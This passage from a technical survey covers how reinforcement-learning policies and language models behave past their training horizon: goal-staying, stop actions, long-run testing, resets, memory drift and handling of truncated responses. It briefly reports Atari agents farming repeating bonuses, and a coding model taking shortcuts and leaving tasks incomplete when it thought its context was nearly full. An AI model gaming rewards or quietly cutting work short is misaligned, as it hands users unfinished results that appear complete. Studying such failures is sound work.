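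Swaminathan and colleagues argue that the intermediate targets teach the agent to stay, because it often reaches a target before the 25 steps are over and waits there. DCP stayed much longer than Direct-DCP on all three Pusher tasks, which supports this. But Direct-DCP stayed longer on four of the five Ant tasks, although on AntPush only two of its five training runs ever succeeded. The benefit of intermediate targets therefore seems to depend on the task. An Ant may need most of the 25 steps to reach its target, which would leave it little practice at waiting.

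The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On PusherHard, Direct-DCP reached the goal in more runs than DCP (69 percent versus 48 percent) but spent fewer steps there on average (247 versus 281).

### Training past arrival and rewarding the stay

The most direct remedy is to let training episodes continue after the agent reaches the goal. The policy then has to act at the goal, and the learner gets data on the results of those actions. Continuing the episode also removes the incentive to hover beside the goal, because reaching it no longer cuts off later rewards.

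The designer also has to check the reward, because it determines which behavior the data from longer episodes favor. As with the charging dock, a reward for entering the goal would teach the robot to leave and come back. Suppose instead that every step ending outside cell 4 of the seven-cell corridor gives a reward of −1, with γ = 0.9. Starting from cell 4, the discounted return is 0 for staying, about −5.3 for repeatedly leaving and coming back, and −10 for leaving and never returning.

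Continuing training episodes after the agent reaches its goal still leaves its behavior past the new time limit untested. The policy may also get little practice at returning after a disturbance, because a policy that stays well rarely leaves the goal region. An agent that arrives at step 150 of a 1,000-step episode spends 85 percent of its steps at the goal, which is a lot of data and may be more than the designer needs.

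Rewarding the stay directly, or requiring a minimum stay, makes better use of those steps, but only up to the designer's limit. That limit was 32 steps in Survival Reinforcement Learning and 1,000 in ChronoSRL. When an episode times out, Bohlinger and Peters leave the missing steps out of the training targets, because nobody knows where the agent would have been. The policy's behavior beyond the limit is still extrapolation. Neither remedy necessarily prevents dithering within the goal region, since every step inside it earns the same credit. ChronoSRL reduces this problem by averaging over three nested regions, so the agent gets more credit near the center.

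### Stop actions in navigation robots

Designers can also give the policy a stop action. In *embodied navigation*, a robot in an unfamiliar building has to find an object or follow directions and then issue a STOP command, which ends the episode. The run succeeds only if the robot is close enough to the goal at that point. In the corridor, a stop action would make cell 4 an ordinary state in which the policy has to act, so the learner would update its action values there. The alternating policy and the one that runs on would both fail because neither ever takes the stop action.

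However, stopping in the right place is hard to learn. *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy that imitates demonstrations of searching for objects in simulated homes. When the policy looked for kinds of objects that had never been goals in training, it came within 0.25 meters of one in 76 percent of runs but succeeded in only 52 percent. The paper attributes this gap to the demonstrations, which contain many steps of searching but only one STOP each. In one run, an earlier system, LightNav-0, came within 0.25 meters of a flower vase at step 40, turned away and stopped 7.4 meters from it at step 280.

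When Liu and colleagues gave the policy a list of the objects in view and the distance to the goal at every step, its success rate rose from 52 to 89 percent and it never stopped in the wrong place, so it could already navigate well enough. In normal use, a second network estimates this information from the camera images. The combined system succeeded in 69.6 percent of runs on a corrected benchmark, compared with 60.8 percent for LightNav-0. When a single network wrote out the information and then acted on it, success was only 50.7 percent, lower than with no such information.

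In other systems, failing to stop at the goal accounts for a smaller share of failures. *Uni-LaViRA* (2026) reports 1,800 trials in which the agent had to get within 3 meters of its goal or do a similar task. In 9.6 percent of them, or about a quarter of the failures, the agent reached the goal and then walked away. In *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), 8.9 percent of runs came within 3 meters and failed, but 34.0 percent stopped without ever getting that close. A perfect stopping rule raised success in one training run from 53.6 to 72.5 percent. In the tests in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost always issued a STOP, and only one to three of the failures in each set of runs had entered the goal area. An evaluator should count missed stops and early stops separately,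 because a policy that stops more readily will miss fewer stops but stop early more often.

A stop action also creates a new terminal state, because the simulator ends the run at STOP. The policy therefore isn't trained in what to do afterwards. A wheeled robot on level ground can switch off its motors, but a humanoid needs a controller that keeps it balanced. The robot also needs a rule for starting again if somebody pushes it away or moves the object, and runs that end at the first STOP don't test that rule.

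Robot policies don't necessarily stay still when they have nothing to do. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Without an instruction, none held still, and five carried out one of the scene's available tasks in 30.5 to 94.0 percent of runs. Extra training on examples of inaction stopped the arm from touching objects but didn't reliably keep it still. These tests cover the time before a task, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens after one. They do suggest that a designer who wants a robot to wait at its goal has to train and test waiting as a separate skill.

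## Running a policy longer than it was trained

Even when training rewards a policy for staying at the goal for a long time, it covers only a limited number of steps. The most direct way to find out what the policy does after that is to run it for longer.

### Setting up the test

The tester first freezes the policy's network weights and any running averages used to rescale its inputs. Otherwise, the results would reflect further learning as well as the trained policy's behavior.

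Next, the tester has to remove the endings that were used only in training. Gym added a time limit to its standard environments by default, and Pardo and colleagues had to remove it for their experiments on unlimited tasks. If training episodes also ended at the goal, the tester has to remove that ending and its reset too. A fall can still end the run if the robot can't get up, but the software should record when the fall happened before starting again.

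When a robot gets stuck, its policy is at fault only if the task allows the robot to get free. For their tests without resets, Wan and colleagues chose tasks in which a robot can get from almost any state to any other. They also widened the range of the Ant's leg joints so that it could recover after flipping over. They left out Hopper because no policy can make it stand up after it falls.

Trouble may start just after the training horizon or much later, so it makes sense to increase run lengths by a roughly constant factor, for example to 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the horizon. The longest run should last at least as long as the policy will have to work unattended. Runs should start from varied states, including the final states of some earlier long runs. The tester also needs policies from several training runs, because changing only the random seed can change how the trained policy behaves.

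A policy's behavior in longer runs also depends on whether it samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a robot that learns from a demonstration containing a ten-step pause. A policy that sees only the current observation can't tell the first step of the pause from the tenth, so it may wait much longer than the demonstrator did. In the demonstration, nine of the ten idle steps lead to more waiting and one leads to movement. A policy that samples actions in these proportions is still waiting after 20 steps in about 12 percent of runs, while one that always takes the most common action waits forever. In tests that last only as long as the training episodes, both problems would show up only as time-outs.

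During the run, the tester should record the time and type of every failure, the reward in successive windows of equal length, and any state or sequence of states that recurs. An average over the whole run can hide the fact that a policy worked well only for the first tenth. It also helps to record whether the inputs leave their training range, as the Swimmer's angle did in the experiments without resets.

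The scores need a baseline, such as a policy that acts at random or does nothing. In Wan and colleagues' version of Humanoid, which resets the robot after a fall, a random policy earned a reward of about 4.6 per step. Policies trained on episodes that ended with a fall earned between 5.3 and 6.2. Much of this reward is a bonus for staying upright, so without the baseline a reader might mistake 5.3 for a good result.

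### What a short test can rule out

Suppose a walking robot completes 100 runs of 1,000 steps without a fall. If its probability of falling is the same number p at every step, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^100,000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/100,000

The test therefore can't rule out a rate of 3 falls per 100,000 steps. At that rate, the robot would have about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of completing a million steps without falling.

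| Steps tested without a fall | Upper bound on falls per million steps | Chance of surviving a million steps at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 1 million | 3 | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 74% |
| 59 million | 0.05 | 95% |

To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of million-step runs will succeed, a tester would need 59 such runs without a fall.

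A trained policy can fall so rarely that short tests easily miss it. Wan and colleagues ran ten Humanoid policies for 10,000 steps each. The policies had been trained with the algorithm TD3 on episodes that ended with a fall. They averaged 0.4 resets each, or one per 25,000 steps. If all ten policies fell at this constant rate, about 96 percent of 1,000-step runs would finish without a fall, but only about 2 percent of 100,000-step runs would.

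The failure rate may also change during a run. A robot that leans a little further at every step and always falls at step 5,000 would pass every 1,000-step test, however often the tester repeated it. A single run of 10,000 steps would reveal the fall. Many short runs are better for testing different starting states, so a tester with a fixed number of steps should divide them between long and short runs.

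The number of separately trained policies matters too. In *Completion vs Optimality*, Maass and Janzen (2026) found one pattern of behavior in 8 of 10 training runs. The 95 percent interval for how often such training produces the pattern is 44 to 97 percent, and testing the same ten policies for longer wouldn't narrow it.

### The Hopper and the cube pusher

The Hopper that hopped for a million steps shows how far good behavior can extend beyond training. Pardo and colleagues give the length of its training episodes as 200 steps in their introduction, but as 300 in the description of the experiment and the legend of the results plot, so 300 is the safer figure for the published experiment. With that figure, the run was more than 3,000 times as long as a training episode, and it ended only because the evaluation was limited to a million steps. Pardo and colleagues also published a video of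 the hopping.

The plotted scores are weaker evidence. For Hopper and Walker2d, the plots show the discounted sum of rewards with γ = 0.99, so a reward at step 500 counts for less than 1 percent of its size. A robot that fell at step 1,000 would score almost the same as one that never fell. Run lengths or undiscounted rewards are better measures of how long a policy lasts.

In the cube-pushing task, a ball on a flat surface has to push a cube to a target. When the cube touches the target, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the target moves to a new random position, so the task can go on forever. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the policy trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained with standard PPO.

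This task suits long runs because each new target poses much the same problem as a training episode. Its designers also made the inner edge of the surrounding wall stop the cube but let the ball through, so the ball can get behind a cube stuck in a corner. With an ordinary wall, a stuck cube could have made the rest of the run useless.

### When the training length matters

In *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020) found a policy that got worse in longer tests. They trained policies to explore without reward by visiting the available states as evenly as possible. They measured evenness with *entropy*, which is highest when all states are equally likely.

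In a simulated space with four rooms, Mutti and colleagues found that a policy trained on 200-step runs did poorly in longer tests. It couldn't cover all four rooms evenly in 200 steps, so it had learned to favor places that were easy to reach. Policies trained on longer runs took more time to spread out but reached a higher entropy. A Humanoid policy trained by the same method still explored well in longer tests. Mutti and colleagues explain that its environment had no obstacles, so short training runs didn't teach it to favor particular places.

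Maass and Janzen found a case where training length made almost no difference. In their simulation, a bricklayer chooses how hard to work in each year of a 49-year career. Hard work earns more at first but gradually damages the knees. They trained ten policies on each of four career lengths (13, 20, 30 and 49 years) and tested all of them on the full 49 years.

At every training length, 6 to 8 of the ten policies learned the same pattern, with maximum effort in the first year and less and less afterwards. Under all of these policies, a measure of knee health fell from 1 to about 0.52, compared with 0.79 under the best plan, which the researchers computed by backward induction. Those trained on 13 years therefore did as well as those trained on 49, but all of them had learned a poor plan.

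Maass and Janzen trace this to the start of training. After about 1 percent of training in the 49-year version, all eight policies with this pattern had settled on maximum effort in the first year, before the long-term damage could influence them. In a second simulation, of a basketball career, the results agreed for three of four training lengths. Both simulations run on the same program, and neither includes a test of a policy beyond the longest career used in training. The results therefore show that a short training horizon can be enough for a longer test, but they don't show what any of these policies would do in an unlimited run.

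The outcomes likely differ because of how much of the long run already occurs within a training episode. A Hopper takes many hops in 300 steps, and each hop prepares the next. The four rooms take more than 200 steps to explore, so the policy never had the chance to learn to explore them properly. Before running a test, it therefore helps to ask what a good policy would have to do later that it never had time to do in training.

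### Atari games without a time limit

Atari 2600 games were a standard test of reinforcement learning for years, and researchers usually stopped each game after 5 or 30 minutes. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde removed this limit in both training and testing, apart from a safeguard at 100 hours. They tested Rainbow, then a leading algorithm, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. On their scale, 0 percent is random play and 100 percent is the human world record.

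| Algorithm and measure | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, median score | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow, mean score | 14.86% | 17.09% | 24.54% |
| Rainbow, games above the world record | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN, median score | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |
| Rainbow-IQN, mean score | 17.62% | 20.18% | 30.89% |
| Rainbow-IQN, games above the world record | 0 | 1 | 4 |

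The medians hardly changed, so extra time made little difference in a typical game. The means rose much more, probably because the agents could play a few games almost indefinitely. In an easy game such as Atlantis, where the agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. All good agents score nearly the same in such a game. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to play indefinitely in all five training runs and Rainbow in none, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in short games.

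Longer games didn't help when an agent had learned to avoid playing. In Tennis and Pitfall, random exploration loses many more points than it wins, so agents learn to do nothing. In Tennis, they don't serve. The developers of the Atari test software added a time limit partly to make sure every game ended. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that agents learn to do nothing even with the limit, and that the limit distorts the scores in all other games.

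Removing the limit also exposed faults in the software. BattleZone consistently reached a state in which the game never ended, and Yar's Revenge did so less often. Even 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game, which suggested that the fault was in the emulator rather than the trained policy. One such game could ruin a whole training run, so Toromanoff and colleagues proposed stopping any game after 5 minutes without a reward.

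This rule saves computing time, but it can't detect an agent that repeats a loop that keeps earning reward. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect it over and over until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. The rule could also stop a good policy in a task where rewards are more than 5 minutes apart. In a test of long-run behavior, the tester should record these stops separately and inspect the last few minutes before each one.

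Even the score can be unreliable in a long game. In Asterix, the emulator subtracted a million points whenever the score reached a million, so the recorded scores varied between zero and a million although the agent was playing almost perfectly. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommend checking for very large negative rewards.

These algorithms are old, but the time long tests take still limits evaluation. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) still used the 30-minute limit, and its agent played for the full half hour in many games from early in training. A full evaluation with 100 games at a time would have lengthened some training runs from 23 hours to more than 120, so the researchers chose a faster method.

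### What resets had supplied

A policy that does well in episodes may depend on the resets. Resets take a learner out of bad states, as with the stuck humanoid, and keep its inputs within a familiar range, as with the drifting Swimmer. The second effect can be large. Without resets, Wan and colleagues' fix for the Swimmer's angle improved the reward rates of three algorithms by 347 to 1,608 percent.

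A policy can also learn to rely on resets. Wan and colleagues trained policies in a version of Humanoid where each fall subtracted 10 points, but the robot was then reset to standing and could keep collecting reward. With TD3, these policies averaged 7.9 points per step, compared with 5.7 for policies trained on episodes that ended with a fall. But they fell about 112 times in 10,000 steps, or once every 90 steps. If nobody were there to pick the robot up, the higher-scoring policy would be useless within seconds.

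Changing the penalty for a reset can change this behavior. With another algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, raising the penalty for a fall from 1 to 100 reduced the number of falls from 215 to about 2 in 10,000 steps. The reward, not counting the penalty, stayed almost the same at 7.6 per step, so the frequent falls had been unnecessary. A designer who plans to run a robot without resets should penalize them heavily in training, and a tester should report both a policy's reward and the number of resets it needed.

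To avoid resetting real robots by hand, some researchers train a second policy alongside the main one, for example to return the robot to its starting position between attempts. Wan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that several algorithms designed for this kind of training did much worse without any resets. Resets had kept the robots close to the starting and goal states, where they had the most practice.

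Wan and colleagues also let the policy decide when to reset, as a cleaning robot might signal that it needs to be carried back to its dock when caught in cables. This worked about as well as automatic resets in many cases. In Humanoid, however, all four algorithms did considerably worse, and one fell below the random baseline of 4.6. The policy had to recognize when it could no longer recover, which automatic resets had done for it.

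### How a memory can drift

The internal memory of a *recurrent policy* is a second source of trouble in long runs. This memory is a list of numbers that the policy updates at every step and uses to choose its next action. It usually starts at zero in each training episode. In a long run, it can reach values that never occurred in training, even if the robot and its surroundings are in states similar to those in training.

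For example, a policy's memory might be a single number h that starts at 0. At every step, the policy multiplies h by 0.999 and adds an input of 1. h reaches about 394 by the end of a 500-step training episode, but about 982 after 4,000 steps, and it eventually settles near 1,000. In training, the network that reads h never had to choose an action for values above 394. If the policy multiplied h by 0.99 instead, h would reach 99 within the training episode and stay below 100 afterward, so a longer run would barely exceed the values reached in training. The risk is therefore greatest for memories that change slowly compared with the length of a training episode.

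Training on short segments creates a similar mismatch. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes the common practice of training a policy's memory on fixed-length pieces of an episode, then letting that memory build up over the whole episode in tests. According to the paper, this usually does little harm. But most such tests stop at the end of an ordinary episode, so they provide limited evidence about much longer runs.

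Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, studied the problem in recurrent language models. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 words or word fragments, the spread of the memory's values almost doubled by position 8,192. Models that failed on long sequences also relied too heavily on the first part of the input. The researchers conclude that such a model adapts too closely to the memory states that occur early in a sequence and performs poorly when it reaches others.

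Their remedy is to start some training sequences with the final memory from a different sequence instead of zero. With 500 extra training steps, about 0.1 percent of the original training, models trained on sequences of length 2,000 or so could handle lengths of 128,000. The values in the memory were even larger than before at almost every position, which suggests that the models had failed because they weren't trained on such states, not because of the size of the values alone. The same approach could work for a robot, but a robot's actions also affect what it observes next, so a small error caused by the memory could lead it into unfamiliar situations as well.

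*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests memory drift in control policies. The researchers trained policies on tasks of up to 500 steps, froze them and ran them for 4,000 steps without clearing their memory. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and then a door, which stay in the same places. In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in a hidden maze and work out what its controls do. The environment still returned the agent to the start after each attempt, so the experiment mainly tested memory, not whether the agent could manage without resets.

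The table compares several kinds of memory. The scores are doors opened in Key-to-Door and goals reached in MazeRunner.

| Memory | Key-to-Door, first 500 steps | Key-to-Door, last 500 of 4,000 | MazeRunner, last 500 of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size summary, rewritten every 32 steps | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Fixed-size summary, with each update added to the last | 29.8 | 45.2 | 5.0 |
| Standard recurrent network (GRU) | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
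| Complete history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Growing collection of summaries | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| At most the last 32 steps | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

In the first 500 steps of Key-to-Door, the five policies with a longer memory each opened between 27 and 30 doors, but by the end of the run their scores ranged from 11 to 46. The best ones improved because they no longer had to search for the key. In MazeRunner, the extra memory had begun to hurt performance, and the policy limited to its last 32 steps did much better than those that stored a growing record.

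To find the cause, Wang and colleagues cleared the memory at the start of each attempt in MazeRunner. This prevented the decline for the policy with the summary that adds up its updates. That summary's values had drifted steadily in one direction until they were tens of times larger than those of the rewritten summary. Clearing the memory also helped the policy with a growing collection of summaries, but not the policy with the complete history, so something other than the stored history must have contributed to the latter's failure.

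A memory can also remain stable but become outdated. When Wang and colleagues changed the Key-to-Door layout every 500 steps, the GRU opened fewer than two doors per new layout, compared with about 41 in the last 500 steps when the layout stayed the same. The policy with the rewritten summary averaged about nine and recovered in only a third of the new layouts. A long run in an unchanging environment therefore can't show whether a policy will cope when the environment changes.

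A recurrent policy's memory does not always drift over a long run. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained several kinds of recurrent policy on mazes and video games, keeping the memory when the environment reset. Once the policies had adapted to a task, their memories settled into repeating loops and returned to them after small disturbances. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the resets, which repeatedly give the memory a similar sequence of inputs. Without resets, the inputs may still repeat for a robot walking with a steady gait, but they do not for a robot wandering through new surroundings.

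For any policy with a memory, the tester should therefore record the memory's values throughout the run and compare them with their range in training. If the reward declines, clearing the memory in a few copies of the run shows whether the memory is causing the decline. Clearing it routinely is a poor permanent fix if the policy depends on the stored information. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly cleared the rewritten summary, the policy lost its advantage on every task, and on some it did worse than a policy trained without a summary.

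## Language models past their training length and after the task is done

In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is usually one response to a prompt. For an agent, it is a whole run of issuing commands and reading the results. Each action adds a *token*, a word or part of a word, to the text. Developers limit the number of tokens or turns to save computing time, and the software cuts off any response that reaches the limit, which is a time-out. Otherwise the episode ends when the model writes a stop token. The policy chooses this ending, as a navigation robot does with its STOP command, and gets no training in what to do afterwards. A program then checks the answer and gives one reward for the whole episode.

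### What a cut-off response is worth

Many language-model recipes can't bootstrap at a time-out because they have no value estimates. They use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a group contains two correct responses, two wrong ones and four that hit the cap. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. Training therefore discourages the unfinished responses as much as the wrong ones, even if some were about to reach the answer.

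Developers can instead *mask* cut-off responses, or leave them out of the update. If they remove all four before computing the average, the correct responses get an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, keeps cut-off runs in the group's average but excludes their tokens from the update.

*DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, compares these options on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. Masking raised the score from 30 to 36 percent. The recipe also adds a gradual penalty, which is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and falls in a straight line to −1 at the cap of 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so one with 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Another change raised the score to 38 percent, and adding the penalty then raised it to 41. The researchers added the techniques one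 after another, so the gains may depend on the order.

Later results on masking conflict. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks, found a clear benefit from masking with a cap of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 the mask mostly removed unproductive responses. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), training with a cap of 32,000 worked better without masking. *VL Norm* (2025) reports that masking produced the longest responses and no improvement, probably because nothing discouraged excessive length. The results probably differ because a short cap cuts off many sound responses, whereas most responses that reach a long cap are rambling.

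The results for agents are harder to reconcile. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, masking made the reward decline until training collapsed, although an earlier project, DeepSWE, had recommended masking. *SWE-Master* attributes the difference to its harder data and to the extensive imitation training its model had already received. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), by contrast, the run with masking improved from 0.487 to 0.914, while the run without it peaked at 0.573 and then fell to 0.078.

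*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one way masking can fail. Many good runs hit the length cap, and removing them left too few runs with different rewards in each group. If all the remaining runs in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Raising the cap solved this by letting the good runs finish.

Other recipes judge fewer unfinished responses. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi k1.5 stores an unfinished response and resumes it in a later training step, so the beginning comes from an older version of the policy. DeepScaleR raised its cap during training from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. It used about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout.

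### Endings caused by the agent and by the infrastructure

An agent run can also end because a server crashes. Counting the crash as a failure can do more harm than dropping the run. Suppose seven of eight runs succeed and a server fault stops the eighth. If that run scores 0, its advantage is −2.65 and each success gets 0.38, so the model learns to avoid whatever it was doing when the server failed. If the developers drop the run before computing the average, the other seven scores are equal, so their advantages are 0 and the model doesn't change.

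*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li et al., 2026) therefore separates endings by their cause. A run scores 0 if the agent wrote an infinite loop or used up its own memory. The software removes a run from the group before scoring if it attributes the fault to the infrastructure, for example when another run exhausted the memory and the system killed this one as well. The attribution can be wrong, since an agent that runs arbitrary code can also crash the server. The researchers did not record how many runs they excluded. Before they stabilized the servers, similar training runs leveled off at a score of about 47, compared with 73 to 74 afterwards. The improvement includes both fewer false failures and fewer lost runs, so it doesn't show how much the scoring rule contributed.

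Endings caused by the agent can deserve different scores too. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives −1 for a malformed command or a single message that the software cuts off. A run that uses up its turns or its total tokens keeps the 0 it earned from the tests, because it was a real attempt. This distinction matters most when training also penalizes length. Without it, a run that breaks off after two turns would receive almost no penalty and could score better than a real attempt of a hundred turns, which is a form of termination bias. *Arctic-SWE* also gives 0 when the surrounding software times out, so a slow machine can still count against the agent.

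*Long-MDR* (2026), on agents that search for information, penalizes idling, looping and reaching the cap only in unsuccessful runs, so a slow but successful run keeps its reward. But it penalizes repeated searches even when the answer is right. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes rules that can mask a single turn, change that turn's advantage, or stop the run and set the run's final reward to zero. These choices all affect what the model learns about when to end an episode.

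### Reasoning past the trained length

*Reasoning models* write out their working before they answer, and they often solve more problems when allowed to write more. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still holds after training with a short cap. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, its accuracy on AIME problems was 34.8 percentage points higher than before training. When both versions could use 64,000 tokens, the trained model's accuracy was 30.2 points lower. It wrote about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with 27,000 before training.

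The reversal occurred in all 18 main training runs, which covered three small models with two caps each. Testing only at the training length would have revealed the improvement but not the reversal. The researchers call the effect *budget internalization*, because a limit meant to save computing time becomes part of the model's behavior.

They also compared ways of treating cut-off responses, in otherwise identical training runs with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved.

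| Treatment of cut-off responses | With 8,000 tokens | With 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No such training | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Score as 0 | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Mask | 38.3 | 59.7 |
| Gradual length penalty | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Force an answer at the cap | 7.0 | 77.2 |

Forcing an answer means ending the model's reasoning at the cap, giving it a short space to answer, and scoring the result. This preserved nearly all the long-run ability but removed the gain at 8,000 tokens. Forcing an answer measures the value of stopping at the cap, unlike bootstrapping at a time-out, which estimates the value of continuing.

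None of the changes that Zavidnyi and colleagues tried kept both advantages. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model gave 32.4 and 70.1 percent. Training on easy school problems, which rarely need 8,000 tokens, gave 20.7 and 72.0 percent.

The effect also appears without reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, each with at most about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. After training on answers that had ended naturally, it solved 83.0 percent of problems when allowed 64,000 tokens. After training on longer answers that the researchers had cut short and forced to a conclusion, it solved 40.4 percent. Both sets had the same length cap, so the artificial endings did more harm than the short length.

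Shorter responses can score nearly as well as longer ones. On a set of programming problems, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored 1 point lower than the original at 64,000 tokens, but used an average of 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300.

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, earlier found that most open reasoning models gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. They explain this with a simple model in which a policy makes one guess after another and recognizes a correct answer when it finds one. If each guess fails with probability p, k independent guesses all fail with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.8, all five guesses fail 33 percent of the time, and all ten fail 11 percent of the time. The policy can also stop before it has found the answer. A short token limit in training rewards improving the first guess and stopping early, which doesn't help when more time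 is available.

The argument depends on the model being better at checking answers than at finding them. Setlur and colleagues trained a model to combine given numbers to reach a target, a task where answers are easy to check, and capped its output at 500 to 1,000 tokens during training. The model kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens. On multiplication, where the same model rarely checked its work, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2 percent.

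Setlur and colleagues trained their final model first on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000. The model continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens. In preliminary tests, a model trained with a 4,000-token cap did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000. Training at 16,000 from the start also did worse than training at 8,000, even when tested at 16,000, because learning from long responses was less stable. They recommend the smallest cap at which the current model can finish most responses and would gain little from twice as many tokens.

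The agents trained by Pu and colleagues fit this advice. They used everyday apps by writing code, with a limit of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens in training. The token cap stopped only 0.18 percent of the training runs. In tests with 100 turns and 61,000 tokens, their success rate rose from 79.5 to 83.2 percent on the standard test and from 54.6 to 66.1 percent on a harder one that includes unfamiliar apps. Sampling was also less random in the longer tests, which may account for part of the gain. The untrained model improved by more on the standard test, from 22.8 to 32.4 percent, so the model could already use extra time before training, and training preserved that ability.

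*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) likewise allows the agent 60 turns in training, to limit cost, and 150 in testing, to leave room for checking and submitting its work. Evidence from both reasoning and agent tasks suggests that whether a model can use the extra turns depends less on the training cap itself than on how often that cap interrupted useful work during training.

### Forcing a model to stop or continue

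*Budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025), makes a model stop earlier or later than it otherwise would. To shorten a response, the software ends the reasoning and asks for an answer. To lengthen it, the software removes the stop token and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues.

Zavidnyi and colleagues used both versions to find out what the capped training had changed. When they forced the original Qwen model to answer after about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose by 56.2 points on graduate-level science questions and by 8.9 points on AIME. The model had often already found the science answers but kept writing until the limit.

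Forcing the trained model to continue helped much less. The researchers added "Wait" up to four times with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The model wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens, but its AIME accuracy didn't change. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on the science questions and 5.0 points on programming. If training had only taught the model to stop too soon, removing the stop should have restored more of the lost accuracy. Setlur and colleagues similarly found that their trained model made better use of extra tokens than a model prompted with "Wait" two to eight times.

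These interventions are the closest equivalent to an extended run past the goal. But they change the input, because "Wait" suggests that the answer may be wrong. A model that then abandons a correct solution might have kept it if the software had only suppressed the stop token.

### Models that know their remaining budget

Zavidnyi and colleagues report that models largely ignore a token budget written in the prompt if they have not trained with one. By contrast, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with an input that sets both the amount of effort and the token budget. Among equally correct answers, the reward favors shorter ones. The trained model adjusts its output length to the requested budget and improves over a wider range of budgets than before reinforcement learning. The developers also changed the mix of training tasks five times, so the effort input may not explain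 all of the improvement.

Knowing the budget can also make a model finish too early. In a 2025 account of rebuilding its coding agent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company Cognition reported that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it believed its context window, the text it can take in at once, was nearly full, and that it often underestimated how much room remained. To fix this, Cognition enabled a window of one million tokens but used only 200,000 of them, so the model behaved as if it had plenty of space. This is the same remedy as holding a robot's clock far from the deadline.

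### Why generated text loops

A model that doesn't stop may repeat itself until it reaches the cap. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When both models always chose the most probable next token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses to AIME problems, compared with 4 percent for the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate. A perfect imitator would loop no more often than its teacher, so the researchers attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

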